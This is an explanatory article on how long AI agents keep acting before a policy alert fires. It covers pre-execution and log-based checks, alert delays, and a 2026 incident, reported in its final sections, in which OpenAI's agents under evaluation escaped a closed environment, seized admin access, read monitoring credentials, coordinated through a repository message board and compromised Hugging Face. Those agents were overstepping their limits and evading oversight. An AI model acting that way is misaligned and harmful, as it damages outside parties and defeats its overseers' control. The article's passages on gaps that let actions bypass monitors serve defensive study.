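# What AI agents do to outside systems before a policy alert fires

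## Agents, policies, alerts and side effects

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out through a tool such as a database query or a web request, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. Organisations use agents to answer support tickets, compile reports and approve purchases. They also set policies, which are stated rules on what an agent may read, send, change or delegate. Agents sometimes break these policies. Monitoring software may detect this and alert a person, but the alert can come minutes, days or weeks later, and the agent often keeps working in the meantime. It may call outside services, pass data to other agents or change records that belong to somebody else, and switching it off does not undo these actions.

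### How an agent acts

The language model inside an agent produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer states which operations are available and what inputs each one takes. The model determines when to ask for one, and it asks by emitting a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments. Where the developer's own software runs the tools, the cycle goes like this:

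1. The application sends the model the user's message and the list of tools.
2. The model answers with one or more tool calls.
3. The application runs each tool: it queries the database, sends the e-mail or writes the file.
4. The application sends the results back to the model, along with the earlier messages.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model gives a final answer or stops for some other reason.

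OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same sequence for the company's models. Its example tools include one that issues refunds and one that sends e-mail, and it advises developers to assume that any response may contain several calls.

The outside world changes at step 3. After step 2, a refund is still a line of text in the application's memory, and the application could discard it at no cost to anyone. After step 3 the money has moved. (There is one exception, at step 4. If another company hosts the model, the results of every query travel to that company too, though an operator who rents a model has in effect accepted that transfer beforehand.)

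A pre-execution check, which must pass before the software carries out a tool call, therefore has to run between steps 2 and 3. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe a firewall that does this. They say most current agent software executes tool calls with little or no checking, though they surveyed no deployments. For some tools, the developer cannot add such a check. Anthropic's own servers run web searches and code execution for Claude, and the tool has usually finished by the time the developer's application sees the call. The developer controls such a tool mainly by choosing whether to enable it.

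A side effect is any change outside the agent's working context that remains if someone switches the agent off. The term covers refunds, sent e-mails, altered records and disclosed information. For example, a company that has received a customer's address still has it after the agent stops, even if no database has changed.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes generative AI as making content "intended for human use or action". A chatbot's bad answer therefore harms no system until someone acts on it. With an agent, software acts on the model's output directly, so a mistake can reach a database without anyone reading it first.

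### Policies and violations

A rule counts as a policy here only if people or software can check whether an agent has kept to it. Many operators write their rules into the agent's prompt, for example "never send customer data without approval". Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that such a sentence makes a violation less likely and does nothing to stop one. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but it offers a precise definition of a policy, as a function:

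$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose. $P_i$ is its path, the list of steps it has taken so far. $s^*$ is the action the agent proposes next, and $\Sigma$ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have read which kinds of data. The output is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would break policy $j$, which is 0 or 1 for most practical rules.

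The notation shows how much information a monitor needs to recognise a violation. Ordinary access control uses only $A$ and the type of action to decide, for example, whether an agent may query a database. Enforcing a rule against sending confidential data outside the company also requires $P_i$, because the breach lies in sending an e-mail after reading a database, and each action is innocuous on its own. Enforcing a rule that keeps two departments' information apart requires $\Sigma$, because one agent may read the information and another may send it.

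The function also takes a *proposed* action. Kaptein and colleagues note that if the monitor evaluates the function only after the action, on logs, it can flag the violation and raise an alert but can no longer prevent anything.

A violation is the first action that breaks a policy, whether or not anything has detected it. This matches official US usage. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the incident guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definition of an incident from a 2014 federal law. That definition includes violations of security policies and does not require anyone to be aware of them. The guide adds that staff often need further analysis to tell whether a harmful event was an incident. An organisation may therefore be in the middle of an incident for some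 time before it can confirm it, and then has to work out afterwards when the incident began.

### An invented example

The company, the agents and the numbers in this example are fictional.

A company runs two agents, each with its own credential, the secret key or token it uses to identify itself to other systems. Agent A handles support requests. Its policy lets it read customer records only from its own region, check postal addresses with an outside service, and update records in a partner company's database. Agent B sends e-mail to customers. While working on an ordinary support request, with no attacker involved, Agent A reads records from the wrong region and keeps working.

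| Time | What happens | Moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A reads 400 customer records outside its region | Violation |
| 10:01 | A sends 40 of these records to the outside address-checking service | First side effect |
| 10:03 | A hands a summary to B | Side effect |
| 10:05 | A changes 25 records in the partner's database | Side effect |
| 10:07 | B e-mails 30 customers | Side effect |
| 10:12 | The monitor flags A's activity and the alert fires | Detection and alert |
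| 10:20 | A person opens the alert | Decision begins |
| 10:26 | The operator revokes A's credential | A stops |

### Six moments

The example has six moments to distinguish: the violation, the side effect, the detection, the alert, the person's decision and the effective stop. People who discuss incidents often speak of "when we caught it", as if there were only one.

The violation at 10:00 does no lasting damage by itself. It copies 400 records into A's working context, and if the company hosts its own model, nobody outside the company has seen them. If the operator had switched A off within the first minute, the rule would still have been broken, but there would have been very little to clean up. The first side effect comes at 10:01, when the address-checking service receives 40 customers' details.

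Detection is the moment a monitor marks an action or a pattern as suspect, and an alert is the notice then sent to a person or an on-call system. In the example both happen in the same minute, an assumption that favors the company. A monitor can also record its finding only in a log or a dashboard, so that there is a detection but no alert. SC Media, a trade publication for security staff, warns in its guide to agent incidents that a separate monitoring system for agents tends to become "a second console nobody watches". The alert also may not concern the first violation. A monitor might have missed the reading at 10:00 and reacted only to something A did several steps later, and a responder who assumed the alert marked the first violation would then start too late in the log.

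At 10:12, all four side effects have already happened, the last one five minutes earlier. Revoking A's credential the instant the alert fired would not have recalled any of the e-mails or restored any of the partner's records. In real incidents, side effects have also preceded alerts, over much longer periods. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, peaked between July 11 and 13, 2026, and the internal alert that preceded OpenAI's discovery of its own role came on July 19, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

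The example is slow by software standards. According to Yuan and colleagues, a model typically takes roughly 1 to 30 seconds to produce one response. If the tools themselves took no time, a model could produce between 24 and 720 responses in a row during the twelve minutes between violation and alert, and each could include more than one tool call. SC Media's guide describes agents making hundreds of calls to other systems within seconds. It also notes that one changed database record can trigger automated workflows in further systems before anyone detects the change. Any of the 25 records that A altered at 10:05 could trigger such workflows without further action by A.

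After an alert fires, a person must decide what to do. The alert waits eight minutes in the queue, and the person revokes the credential six minutes after opening it. The person may also decide to let the agent continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's on-call staff did this after an alert on June 27, 2026, when they judged that an evaluation with suspicious agent activity did not need to stop. An organisation that counts alerts as successes would have included this one.

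The effective stop is the moment when the agent, and everything it started, can no longer act. The exposure window is the time from the violation to the effective stop. Nelson and colleagues divide incident handling into detecting, responding and recovering. That division is sensible for organizing a security team's work but poor for measuring exposure, because measuring from detection leaves out the first twelve minutes of the example, when every side effect in the table occurred.

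### Why revoking A's credential does not stop B

Agent B broke none of its own rules. Its job is to e-mail customers, and it e-mailed 30 of them after receiving a summary from agent A, which it normally works with. A monitor that examined only B's path would find a routine message followed by a permitted mailing. To detect the problem, it would need the shared record $\Sigma$, with an entry showing that A had read another region's data before handing its work to B.

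Kaptein and colleagues describe a harder case. A financial institution has one agent that advises clients and another that trades, and a rule bars confidential information about pending deals from passing between the two sides. The advisory agent reads deal data, which it is allowed to do, and then delegates a task to the trading agent. The reply can leave the advisory agent holding information from both sides of the barrier. This combination violates the rule even though neither agent has broken it individually. The invented example is easier because A did break a rule, so a monitor has a definite act to find. But that act implicates A, while B sent the e-mails.

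Agents in a group are meant to use each other's work, so it would be odd to design B to distrust A. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a scenario in which other agents gradually come to rely on a procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them. When an intruder takes over one of that agent's tools, the resulting payments appear in the logs under a trusted identity, which delays detection. B relies on A in the same way, although the problem here is a mistake rather than an intruder.

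When the operator revokes A's credential at 10:26, other systems begin to refuse A's requests. B still has the summary and its own credential, so it can send the same 30 customers a reminder at 10:30 or pass the summary to a third agent. The guidance also notes that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task, and these may outlast the agent that created them if they have their own credentials. SC Media's guide warns that teams who do not confirm who delegated what to whom can constrain the wrong identity. The operator in this fictional example constrained one of the right identities, A, but not B. At 10:26 the exposure window has been open for 26 minutes, and it stays open as long as B can act on what A gave it.

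## Why the alert comes after the act

In the invented example, the alert fired twelve minutes after agent A read records from the wrong region, and by then every side effect in the table had occurred. Much of this kind of delay depends on whether the operator set up software to check a tool call before it runs, while the agent is working, or afterwards from logs.

| Placement | Information available | What it can still prevent | Main cost |
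|---|---|---|---|
| Before execution | The proposed call, plus earlier steps if the software keeps a history | The call itself | A short wait on every call, and lost work when the check is wrong |
| Alongside execution | Calls and results as they occur | Later calls, and the remainder of a long-running one | Continuous monitoring, and interruptions from false alarms |
| Afterwards, on logs | The recorded path with its results, often for many agents | Only what the agent would do after somebody reacts | Almost nothing for the agent, but the longest exposure |

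A check before execution has the least information because it works from a proposed call, whose output, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, does not exist yet. A check at 10:00 could have refused A's query if it named the wrong region. But if A searched by surname and the database returned customers from every region, the violation would have shown up only in the result.

Log analysis happens after the agent has acted, so it can draw on results and on other agents' sessions. The operator can also use slow methods, because no agent is waiting for an answer. For some organisations, log analysis is the only option. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a third-party agent service that provides logs but no way for the customer to intercept a call, so every alert comes after the act, however good the customer's monitor is.

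Monitoring during execution covers actions that comply with a policy when they start but break it later. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested this on a simulated robot arm with a mobile base. In half the trials, the robot proposed an action that its policy prohibited. In the rest, the action complied at the start but something went wrong while it ran, such as a person walking into the robot's workspace. The best filters that ran only before execution intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorised actions but detected none of the violations that arose later. With a continuous monitor added, the system detected 61.3% of those later violations.

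The last two numbers are largely predictable from the setup. A filter that checks actions only before approving them will miss anything that happens afterward. The 61.3% mostly reflects a setting, because the simulation decides each detection at random, with an average probability of 0.60. The distinction still applies to software agents, though. A bulk export may comply when it starts but stop complying halfway through if someone reclassifies the data.

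### What a check before execution costs

Aegis, a firewall that Yuan and colleagues built, shows that checking tool calls before they run can take little work to set up. The developer adds a library to the agent's code. When the model emits a tool call, the library pauses execution and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway. The gateway extracts all text from the arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns for known dangers such as database injection and access to password files. It then applies the operator's own policies and returns one of three answers: allow, block or pending. A pending call waits up to five minutes for a person to review it, and the agent does nothing in the meantime.

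Latency is a poor reason for not checking calls beforehand. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The slowest 5% took more than 14.7 milliseconds and the slowest 1% more than 23.1. (The labels on the plot of the same measurements differ slightly, with a median of 8.1.) The test ran on a local deployment, so a distant gateway would take longer. Still, a model needs at least a second or so to produce a response, and if agent A made 36 calls in its twelve minutes, Aegis would have added about 0.3 seconds in total.

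The error rates should be treated with more caution. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the test suite and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 benign calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common form of injection. Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks from documented techniques, in much the same categories as Aegis's patterns, and they acknowledge that it may miss new variants. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of real attacks, Aegis could have blocked them all and still have a true miss rate of about 6%.

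Aegis also checks calls largely one at a time. Its paper describes a limit of 100 requests a minute and automatic loss of access after repeated violations, but no policy based on an agent's earlier steps. None of the 22 patterns would obviously match A's query at 10:00, since it was an ordinary query for the wrong customers. The operator would have had to write a policy about regions to catch it.

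### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Consider the rule "no outside send after reading restricted data". In the notation of Kaptein and colleagues, where $P_i$ is the agent's path so far and $s^*$ the action it proposes next, the rule is:

$$\pi(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s^* \text{ sends data outside and } P_i \text{ contains a restricted read} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

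When an agent proposes to read a restricted file, the function returns 0, because reading is allowed. It returns 1 only when the agent later proposes to e-mail a summary to a supplier. No monitor could detect a violation at the first step, because none has occurred yet. The operator could forbid the read, but then the agent could not do its job.

A check before execution can still stop the e-mail, as long as the earlier read has been recorded. Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a small record for each task, with entries such as the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. The software updates the record after every step, so the check doesn't have to re-examine the whole path each time. For all their example policies, the record contains all the information needed to apply them.

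Some of these policies return a degree of risk instead of a yes or no. Their rule against leaking data divides the highest sensitivity the agent has touched by the maximum on the scale. An agent that has read level 3 data on a four-level scale and proposes an outside send therefore scores 0.75. The software then combines the scores of all policies into the probability that the action breaks at least one of them:

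$$v_i = 1 - \prod_{j} (1 - \pi_j)$$

If a second policy scores the same action at 0.2, the total is $1 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.8$. The operator sets thresholds at which the software lets the action pass, pauses it or ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against real violation rates, so the thresholds rest on judgement. Low scores also accumulate. Ten policies that each return 0.05 give a total of 0.40, which may be enough to stop an action that no single policy would have stopped.

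Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, use finite-state machines for the same purpose. A finite-state machine is a program that is always in one of a few defined states and moves between them when specified events occur. Their example is a bank transfer that needs a manager's approval:

1. The machine starts in an idle state.
2. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the machine moves to "pending approval" and starts a clock.
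3. If a manager approves within 60 seconds, the machine accepts the sequence.
4. If the 60 seconds run out, it reports a violation.

The money may already have moved at step 2, but even a perfect monitor has to wait one minute before it alerts, because the rule is broken only if approval hasn't come by the deadline. To stop an unapproved payment, an operator has to change the rule to require approval before the transfer, which MI9 also supports. The alert then comes before the payment, but legitimate transfers also have to wait for a manager.

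MI9 also delays alerts by briefly buffering events, because events from different systems can arrive out of order. If an event arrives too late for the buffer, the machine may miss a violation and raise no alert, but Wang and colleagues say it will never report a false one. They consider this the right preference for a business because, they argue, halting legitimate work is often the more costly error. That may well be true for their employer, the bank Barclays.

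In an evaluation on 1,033 synthetic scenarios, MI9 detected 99.81% of violations but blocked only 57.8% of attempts at runtime. Two combinations of existing monitoring and policy tools blocked 11.6% and 2.0%. Language models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs and judged the results, so these figures are weak evidence about any real deployment. But the gap between detecting and blocking is what one would expect when many rules can be evaluated only after something has happened, and an operator can learn very little from a detection rate alone about how much the agent did.

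### How long a periodic check takes

Many monitors run on a schedule. Suppose a monitor examines A's activity every $\tau$ minutes, and each check catches an ongoing violation with probability $s$, independently of the other checks. The violation begins at a random moment between two checks, so the next check comes after $\tau/2$ minutes on average. The number of checks needed, counting the successful one, has a mean of $1/s$. The first costs $\tau/2$ and each of the remaining $1/s - 1$ costs a full $\tau$. The mean delay is therefore:

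$$\frac{\tau}{2} + \tau\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right) = \tau\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With a check every 5 minutes and a 50% chance that each check succeeds, the delay comes to 7.5 minutes. The invented example adds 4.5 minutes for alert rules and routing, such as a rule that groups repeated matches before flagging them, for a total of 12 minutes, from 10:00 to 10:12. If agent A makes 3 calls a minute, it makes about 36 before the alert and about 78 by 10:26, when the operator revokes its credential, not counting anything agent B does.

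Even a perfect detector ($s = 1$) on the same schedule would take 2.5 minutes on average to detect a violation, and the original detector checking every minute would take 1.5 minutes. Both are longer than the one minute that passed before A's first side effect. A violation that is hard to recognise ($s = 0.1$) would go unnoticed for 47.5 minutes on average, or about 140 calls.

These are averages, and some violations take much longer to catch. Qin and colleagues use the same model of detection, in which the chance of catching a violation within $k$ checks is $1 - (1-s)^k$. For $s = 0.5$ and three checks, this is 87.5%, so one violation in eight is still undetected after the third check, which comes 10 to 15 minutes after the violation starts.

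The formula also assumes that the violation remains visible to later checks. A's read at 10:00 ended almost immediately, so later checks can find it only if they include past activity. If each check covers only the activity since the previous one, each violation is checked only once, and with $s = 0.5$ the monitor never finds half of them.

The most doubtful assumption is independence. A monitor that misses something once usually does so for a reason, such as a rule that nobody wrote or a tool that does not report to the log, and the reason will still be there five minutes later. Suppose half of all violations are of a kind the monitor recognises easily, with $s = 0.9$, and half are of a kind it mostly overlooks, with $s = 0.1$. The average chance of detection at the first check is still 0.5. But the mean delay is now:

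$$5 \times \left(\frac{1/0.9 + 1/0.1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right) \approx 25 \text{ minutes}$$

This is more than three times the original 7.5. The average of $1/s$ is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of $s$, so an operator who puts the monitor's overall hit rate into the formula will underestimate the delay whenever some violations are harder to detect than others.

In Qin and colleagues' simulation, the monitor detected about 70% or more of the incidents in which the robot used too much force or moved too fast, but only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close. The monitor reacts to people only under the settings for workspaces shared with humans, one of the four configurations tested. Under the other three, it does not react to them by design, so $s$ is zero, the formula gives an infinite delay, and checking more often would change nothing.

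### From a match to a stop

A monitor that finds a match has not yet told anybody. Several further delays come from perfectly reasonable attempts to reduce false alarms.

Batching is the simplest cause of delay. If the agent's software uploads its logs every 5 minutes instead of continuously, an event waits 2.5 minutes on average before the monitor can examine it.

Alert thresholds add a longer delay. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags a harmless agent in 1% of its checks. If it checks every five minutes, it makes 288 checks a day and raises about three false alarms per agent, or nearly three hundred for a company with a hundred agents. The company can reduce these by alerting only after two consecutive matches. If the errors are independent, each agent then causes a false alarm about once in five weeks. But with $s = 0.5$, the mean time to find a real violation rises from 7.5 minutes to 27.5,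 because the monitor now needs six checks on average instead of two. The agent makes 60 more calls on average during the added delay.

The severity rating then determines whether an alert wakes somebody up or waits until morning. Agent alerts are hard to rate because the first sign of trouble may be trivial in itself. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident says the company is developing a framework that defines which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI also intends to specify who may decide to pause or terminate an activity. Without that, a responder who is fairly sure an agent should stop may still have to find someone with the authority to stop it.

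According to the same report, OpenAI aims for its monitors, which examine the models' reasoning and tool use, to trigger a notification within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the paged teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

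These are goals, and the report contains no measurements of how often OpenAI meets them. An organisation that used both periods in full would pause the activity an hour after the monitor found it. An agent working at A's pace would make 180 calls in that hour, in addition to any it made before detection. In the invented example, a person stopped A 14 minutes after the alert, well within the target.

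The more valuable part of OpenAI's policy is probably its default, which is to pause an agent unless there is enough evidence to let it continue. Triage staff often look for enough evidence to stop an agent, and early in an incident they rarely have it. The on-call staff who let an evaluation continue after the June 27 alert had already found that its agents were using a software repository as an improvised message board. They had in effect confirmed that the alert was not a false positive, so the new rule would have required a pause, assuming somebody had rated the alert severe enough to trigger it.

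Wang and colleagues note that terminating a trading agent mid-task can leave positions unhedged, so MI9 has four levels of containment. At the first and mildest, the agent continues under closer monitoring, with human checkpoints for high-risk decisions. The second blocks new plans but lets the agent finish its current task, the third withdraws some of its tools, and the fourth moves it to an environment where tool calls have no outside effect. This is sensible, but the agent can go on producing side effects under the first two levels, so a log entry marked "contained" does not necessarily mark the end of the exposure window.

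### Would blocking beforehand remove the delay?

Operators should block violations that are recognisable from a single call, since a check before execution takes only a few milliseconds. If A's query named the region, a policy on regions could have refused it at 10:00, and nobody would have had anything to clean up. But blocking every risky call instead of relying on alerts has several problems as a general solution.

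False alarms are the most predictable reason. At Aegis's false-positive rate of 1.2%, an agent that makes 180 calls an hour would have about two wrongly flagged, and fifty such agents would have more than a hundred. If one call in 10,000 really breaks a policy, there are around 120 false flags for each real one. Yuan and colleagues suggest exceptions for particular tools, which would have fixed all six errors in their test, though every exception weakens the check. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy in a mode that only logs its results until the operator has validated it. During that trial the check prevents nothing, and the operator has to find violations by reading the logs.

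The operator can send doubtful calls to a person instead of blocking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that when the company's coding agent asked for approval before running commands or changing files, users developed approval fatigue and stopped paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says users approve 97% of these requests. Most requests are probably safe and a diligent reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate does not prove carelessness. But someone who has just approved thirty requests in a row is not in a good position to notice a problem with the next one. Kaptein and colleagues add that a reviewer who has to read a lot of context under time pressure may be no more than a rubber stamp.

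Constant requests also defeat the purpose of an agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* observes that users could not start a large task and walk away. Anthropic's solution is a classifier, a model that reviews each call before it runs. Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's own error rates for the full system, which wrongly stops 0.4% of real traffic and misses 17% of real overreaching actions. The false alarm rate is good, but about one overreaching action in six gets through, and Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The problem of correlated misses also applies here. Three overreaching actions in a row would all get through about 0.5% of the time if misses were independent, but the figure could be close to 17% if they share a cause.

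Some actions never reach a policy check. Aegis does not cover calls the agent makes outside the instrumented library. An agent that can run code may write a script that contacts a service directly, and Kaptein and colleagues warn that a policy engine may treat the whole script as one step, with any violations hidden inside it. They regard complete enforcement as an assumption about the architecture, not a proven result. Qin and colleagues offer a proof that no request can bypass their checks, but it assumes that the robot accepts commands through only one channel. That assumption is plausible for a robot arm but much less so for an agent with a command line, unless the operator isolates the environment in which the code runs. Anthropic describes this isolation as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs its own configuration.

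The policy check can also fail. Kaptein and colleagues argue that where regulation demands guarantees, agents should stop if the policy engine becomes unavailable. But Arcjet, which sells such checks, warns customers in *Anatomy of an Agent Incident* that its basic function allows the action when the check times out, unless the developer tests for this case.

Some steps look harmless individually. Arcjet describes a support agent that receives an e-mail from a supplier announcing new bank details. The agent looks up the supplier, updates the account number and pays an outstanding invoice. Its permissions cover all three actions, the invoice is real and the amount is correct, but a fraudster wrote the e-mail. The warning sign is that a payment follows a change of bank details in the same run and nobody has confirmed the change by another route. Arcjet, which has little reason to invent a limitation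 in its own product, says the product cannot yet refuse the payment on the basis of the two earlier steps. It can only label them so that someone can reconstruct the sequence later.

A check with memory, of the kind Kaptein and colleagues propose, could refuse the payment. But someone must first think of the dangerous combination and write a rule for it. When the combination spans several agents, the check also depends on a shared record of what each has done, which can lag. If one agent reads restricted data and a moment later another proposes sending data outside, the record may not yet include the read. Kaptein and colleagues say the implementation by Kyvvu, a company to which two of them belong, may miss violations in this way when many agents run at once.

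Arcjet's answer to most of these objections is to gate much less. The operator identifies the small set of actions that nobody can undo, typically payments, changes of bank details, deletions and messages to outsiders, and requires a person's approval for those alone. Everything else runs with automatic checks or with monitoring. Reviewers then receive few enough requests to read them, false alarms on routine queries no longer interrupt anyone, and the supplier fraud stops at the change of bank details, provided the reviewer telephones the supplier. The agent may still break policies elsewhere, and the alert may still come late, but less depends on it. (Holding a write back until someone has reviewed it applies the same idea to records.)

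Requiring approval only for irreversible actions seems broadly right, and it is much better than requiring approval for everything or relying on alerts. How well it works depends on the agent. For one that pays invoices, the irreversible actions are few and easy to list. Agent A sends customers' addresses to an outside service in almost every support request, so requiring approval whenever it sends data outside would produce the flood of approvals the rule was meant to avoid. The list is also harder to write than it looks, since even a web search sends its query to another company.

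For an agent like A, the operator can make the gate depend on the agent's path, so that the software holds a send for approval only if the agent has already read data from outside its region. This works even when A searches by surname. At 10:00 the check could not determine which customers the database would return, but by 10:01 the result is part of A's path, and the check can hold the 40 records before they leave the company. The reviewer gets one request, together with the read that triggered it.

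## How long the delay lasted in the incidents of 2026

The delay in the best-documented real case was more than eight days, compared with twelve minutes in the invented example. Agents that OpenAI was testing extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems for the first time at 04:38 UTC on July 11, 2026, and the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came at 12:03 UTC on July 19.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment meant to be closed to the internet, with some safeguards switched off so the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Some agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions and went to look for them. OpenAI later published a list of events timed to the minute, so readers can measure each delay separately.

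### From May 26 to July 20

| Date | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Some reached the internet from a closed environment; others wrote to a Hugging Face repository | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent with internet access it should not have had |
| June 26 | Gained administrator access to an internal software server | No alert listed |
| June 27 | Scanned the internal network | An alert fired; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
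| July 4–5 | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert fired; responders found the takeover and took the server offline |
| July 6–7 | Tried to reach outside addresses and failed | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | No alert listed |
| July 11–13 | Compromised Hugging Face's production systems | No alert listed at OpenAI; Hugging Face cut off access on July 13 |
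| July 16–17 | Continued to target OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked whether its data was affected |
| July 19 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert fired; responders began stopping the runs |
| July 20 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack |

Agents first wrote to an outside platform on May 26. OpenAI attributes those writes to an unrelated research workload and has found no evidence that they were connected to the July attack, so they are better treated as a separate violation with its own exposure window than as the start of a 54-day delay. They still show that agents at OpenAI were changing outside systems more than six weeks before anyone at the company treated this as an emergency.

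The June 27 alert came within about a day of the agents gaining administrator access to the software server, which they were supposed to use only for downloading packages. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the server to reach other parts of the network. The advice to let the run continue is easier to understand because ExploitGym tests hacking ability. Such a test produces a lot of activity that looks like hacking, and a network scan may have seemed part of the exercise. The agents began running their own code on the server two days later and kept their access for another week.

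The alert on July 5 came after the agents had used the server so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Responders noticed the unusual activity while restoring the server, and they opened a security incident almost nine days after the agents had become administrators. The takeover might well have lasted longer if the agents had put less load on the server.

OpenAI responded quickly by ordinary standards, bringing a rebuilt server online within five and a half hours of opening the incident. It removed the shared credential that the agents had abused and reported the flaw to the server software's maker. On July 6, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which suggests that the fixes worked against that method. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 12:06 a.m. on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server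 came online.

### Five and a half hours after the alert

The July 19 alert was for unusual use of the software server's identities. It contained no reference to ExploitGym, and responders made that connection only later. They began stopping the runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That was about 24 times as long as the fictional operator took to stop agent A.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems came in those hours. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from a cloud service, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 15:59 they took full control of a machine the server ran on, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. At 17:34 an agent solved its assigned ExploitGym challenge, three minutes before the responders started shutting the test down.

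OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts would have called for a pause by around 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets. But the responders might not have known what to pause, because their alert pointed to an identity that many workloads could use. OpenAI is only now building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by agent, workload or type of test.

The end of the exposure is also hard to date. By July 20 OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs. By July 23 it had reported that all workloads using the family of models behind most of the attack were shut down. It then found another version still running with little traffic, which it stopped on July 29. There is no evidence that this last version did any harm, but on a strict reading the exposure ended ten days after the alert.

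OpenAI learned from talking to Hugging Face, not from the monitor, that its agents had attacked the company. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives July 16 for this contact, based on a talk by OpenAI.) On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had used them, and it had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. These were the agents' most serious side effects, and OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn about them if Hugging Face had not been investigating too.

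### Why the earlier signals did not stop the agents

The signals before July 19 failed in different ways, and a remedy for one would have done little for the others.

OpenAI's list of key events contains no alert between July 5 and July 19, although in that time agents regained internet access, used leaked credentials and spent more than two days inside another company's systems. Faster paging would not have helped then, because there was no alert to send. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already had monitors that read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs for advanced models and most of its internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these evaluations.

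In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the software server as a message board, and saw instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the communication between agents, so they judged a compromised server without the fact that would have made it look most alarming. The remedy is to set rules on who must be told about such findings. A better detector would have made no difference, since people had already noticed the activity.

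On-call staff investigated the June 27 alert and judged that the run could continue. They had no rule about which findings require a stop, whatever the person on call thinks of them. More monitors would not have fixed this, and could have made it worse by giving the same people more alerts to dismiss.

The response on July 5 is harder to classify because OpenAI took the alert seriously and the evaluations were interrupted for a time, but the responders treated the problem mainly as a server flaw. They closed the flaw and restarted the agents that had found it. OpenAI needed a rule about when to restart agents, such as one requiring an explanation of what they had been trying to do. A rule about when to stop them would not have prevented the restart. OpenAI now promises clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

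OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". The stronger wording seems right at least for June 27, when responders had the main facts.

### Did Hugging Face's monitors work?

Hugging Face also had monitors. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company uses software with language models to separate real security signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals flagged the compromise. The repairs it lists include a change to its alerting so that "a high-severity signal pages a responder in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that paging had not worked well before.

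July 11 was a Saturday. The agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access. The company said in its disclosure on Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so people there probably learned of it on Monday, or late on Sunday at the earliest. All three of OpenAI's dated alerts, on June 27, July 5 and July 19, also fell on a weekend. That may be a coincidence, but most security teams work more slowly on weekends, which gives agents more time to act before anyone responds.

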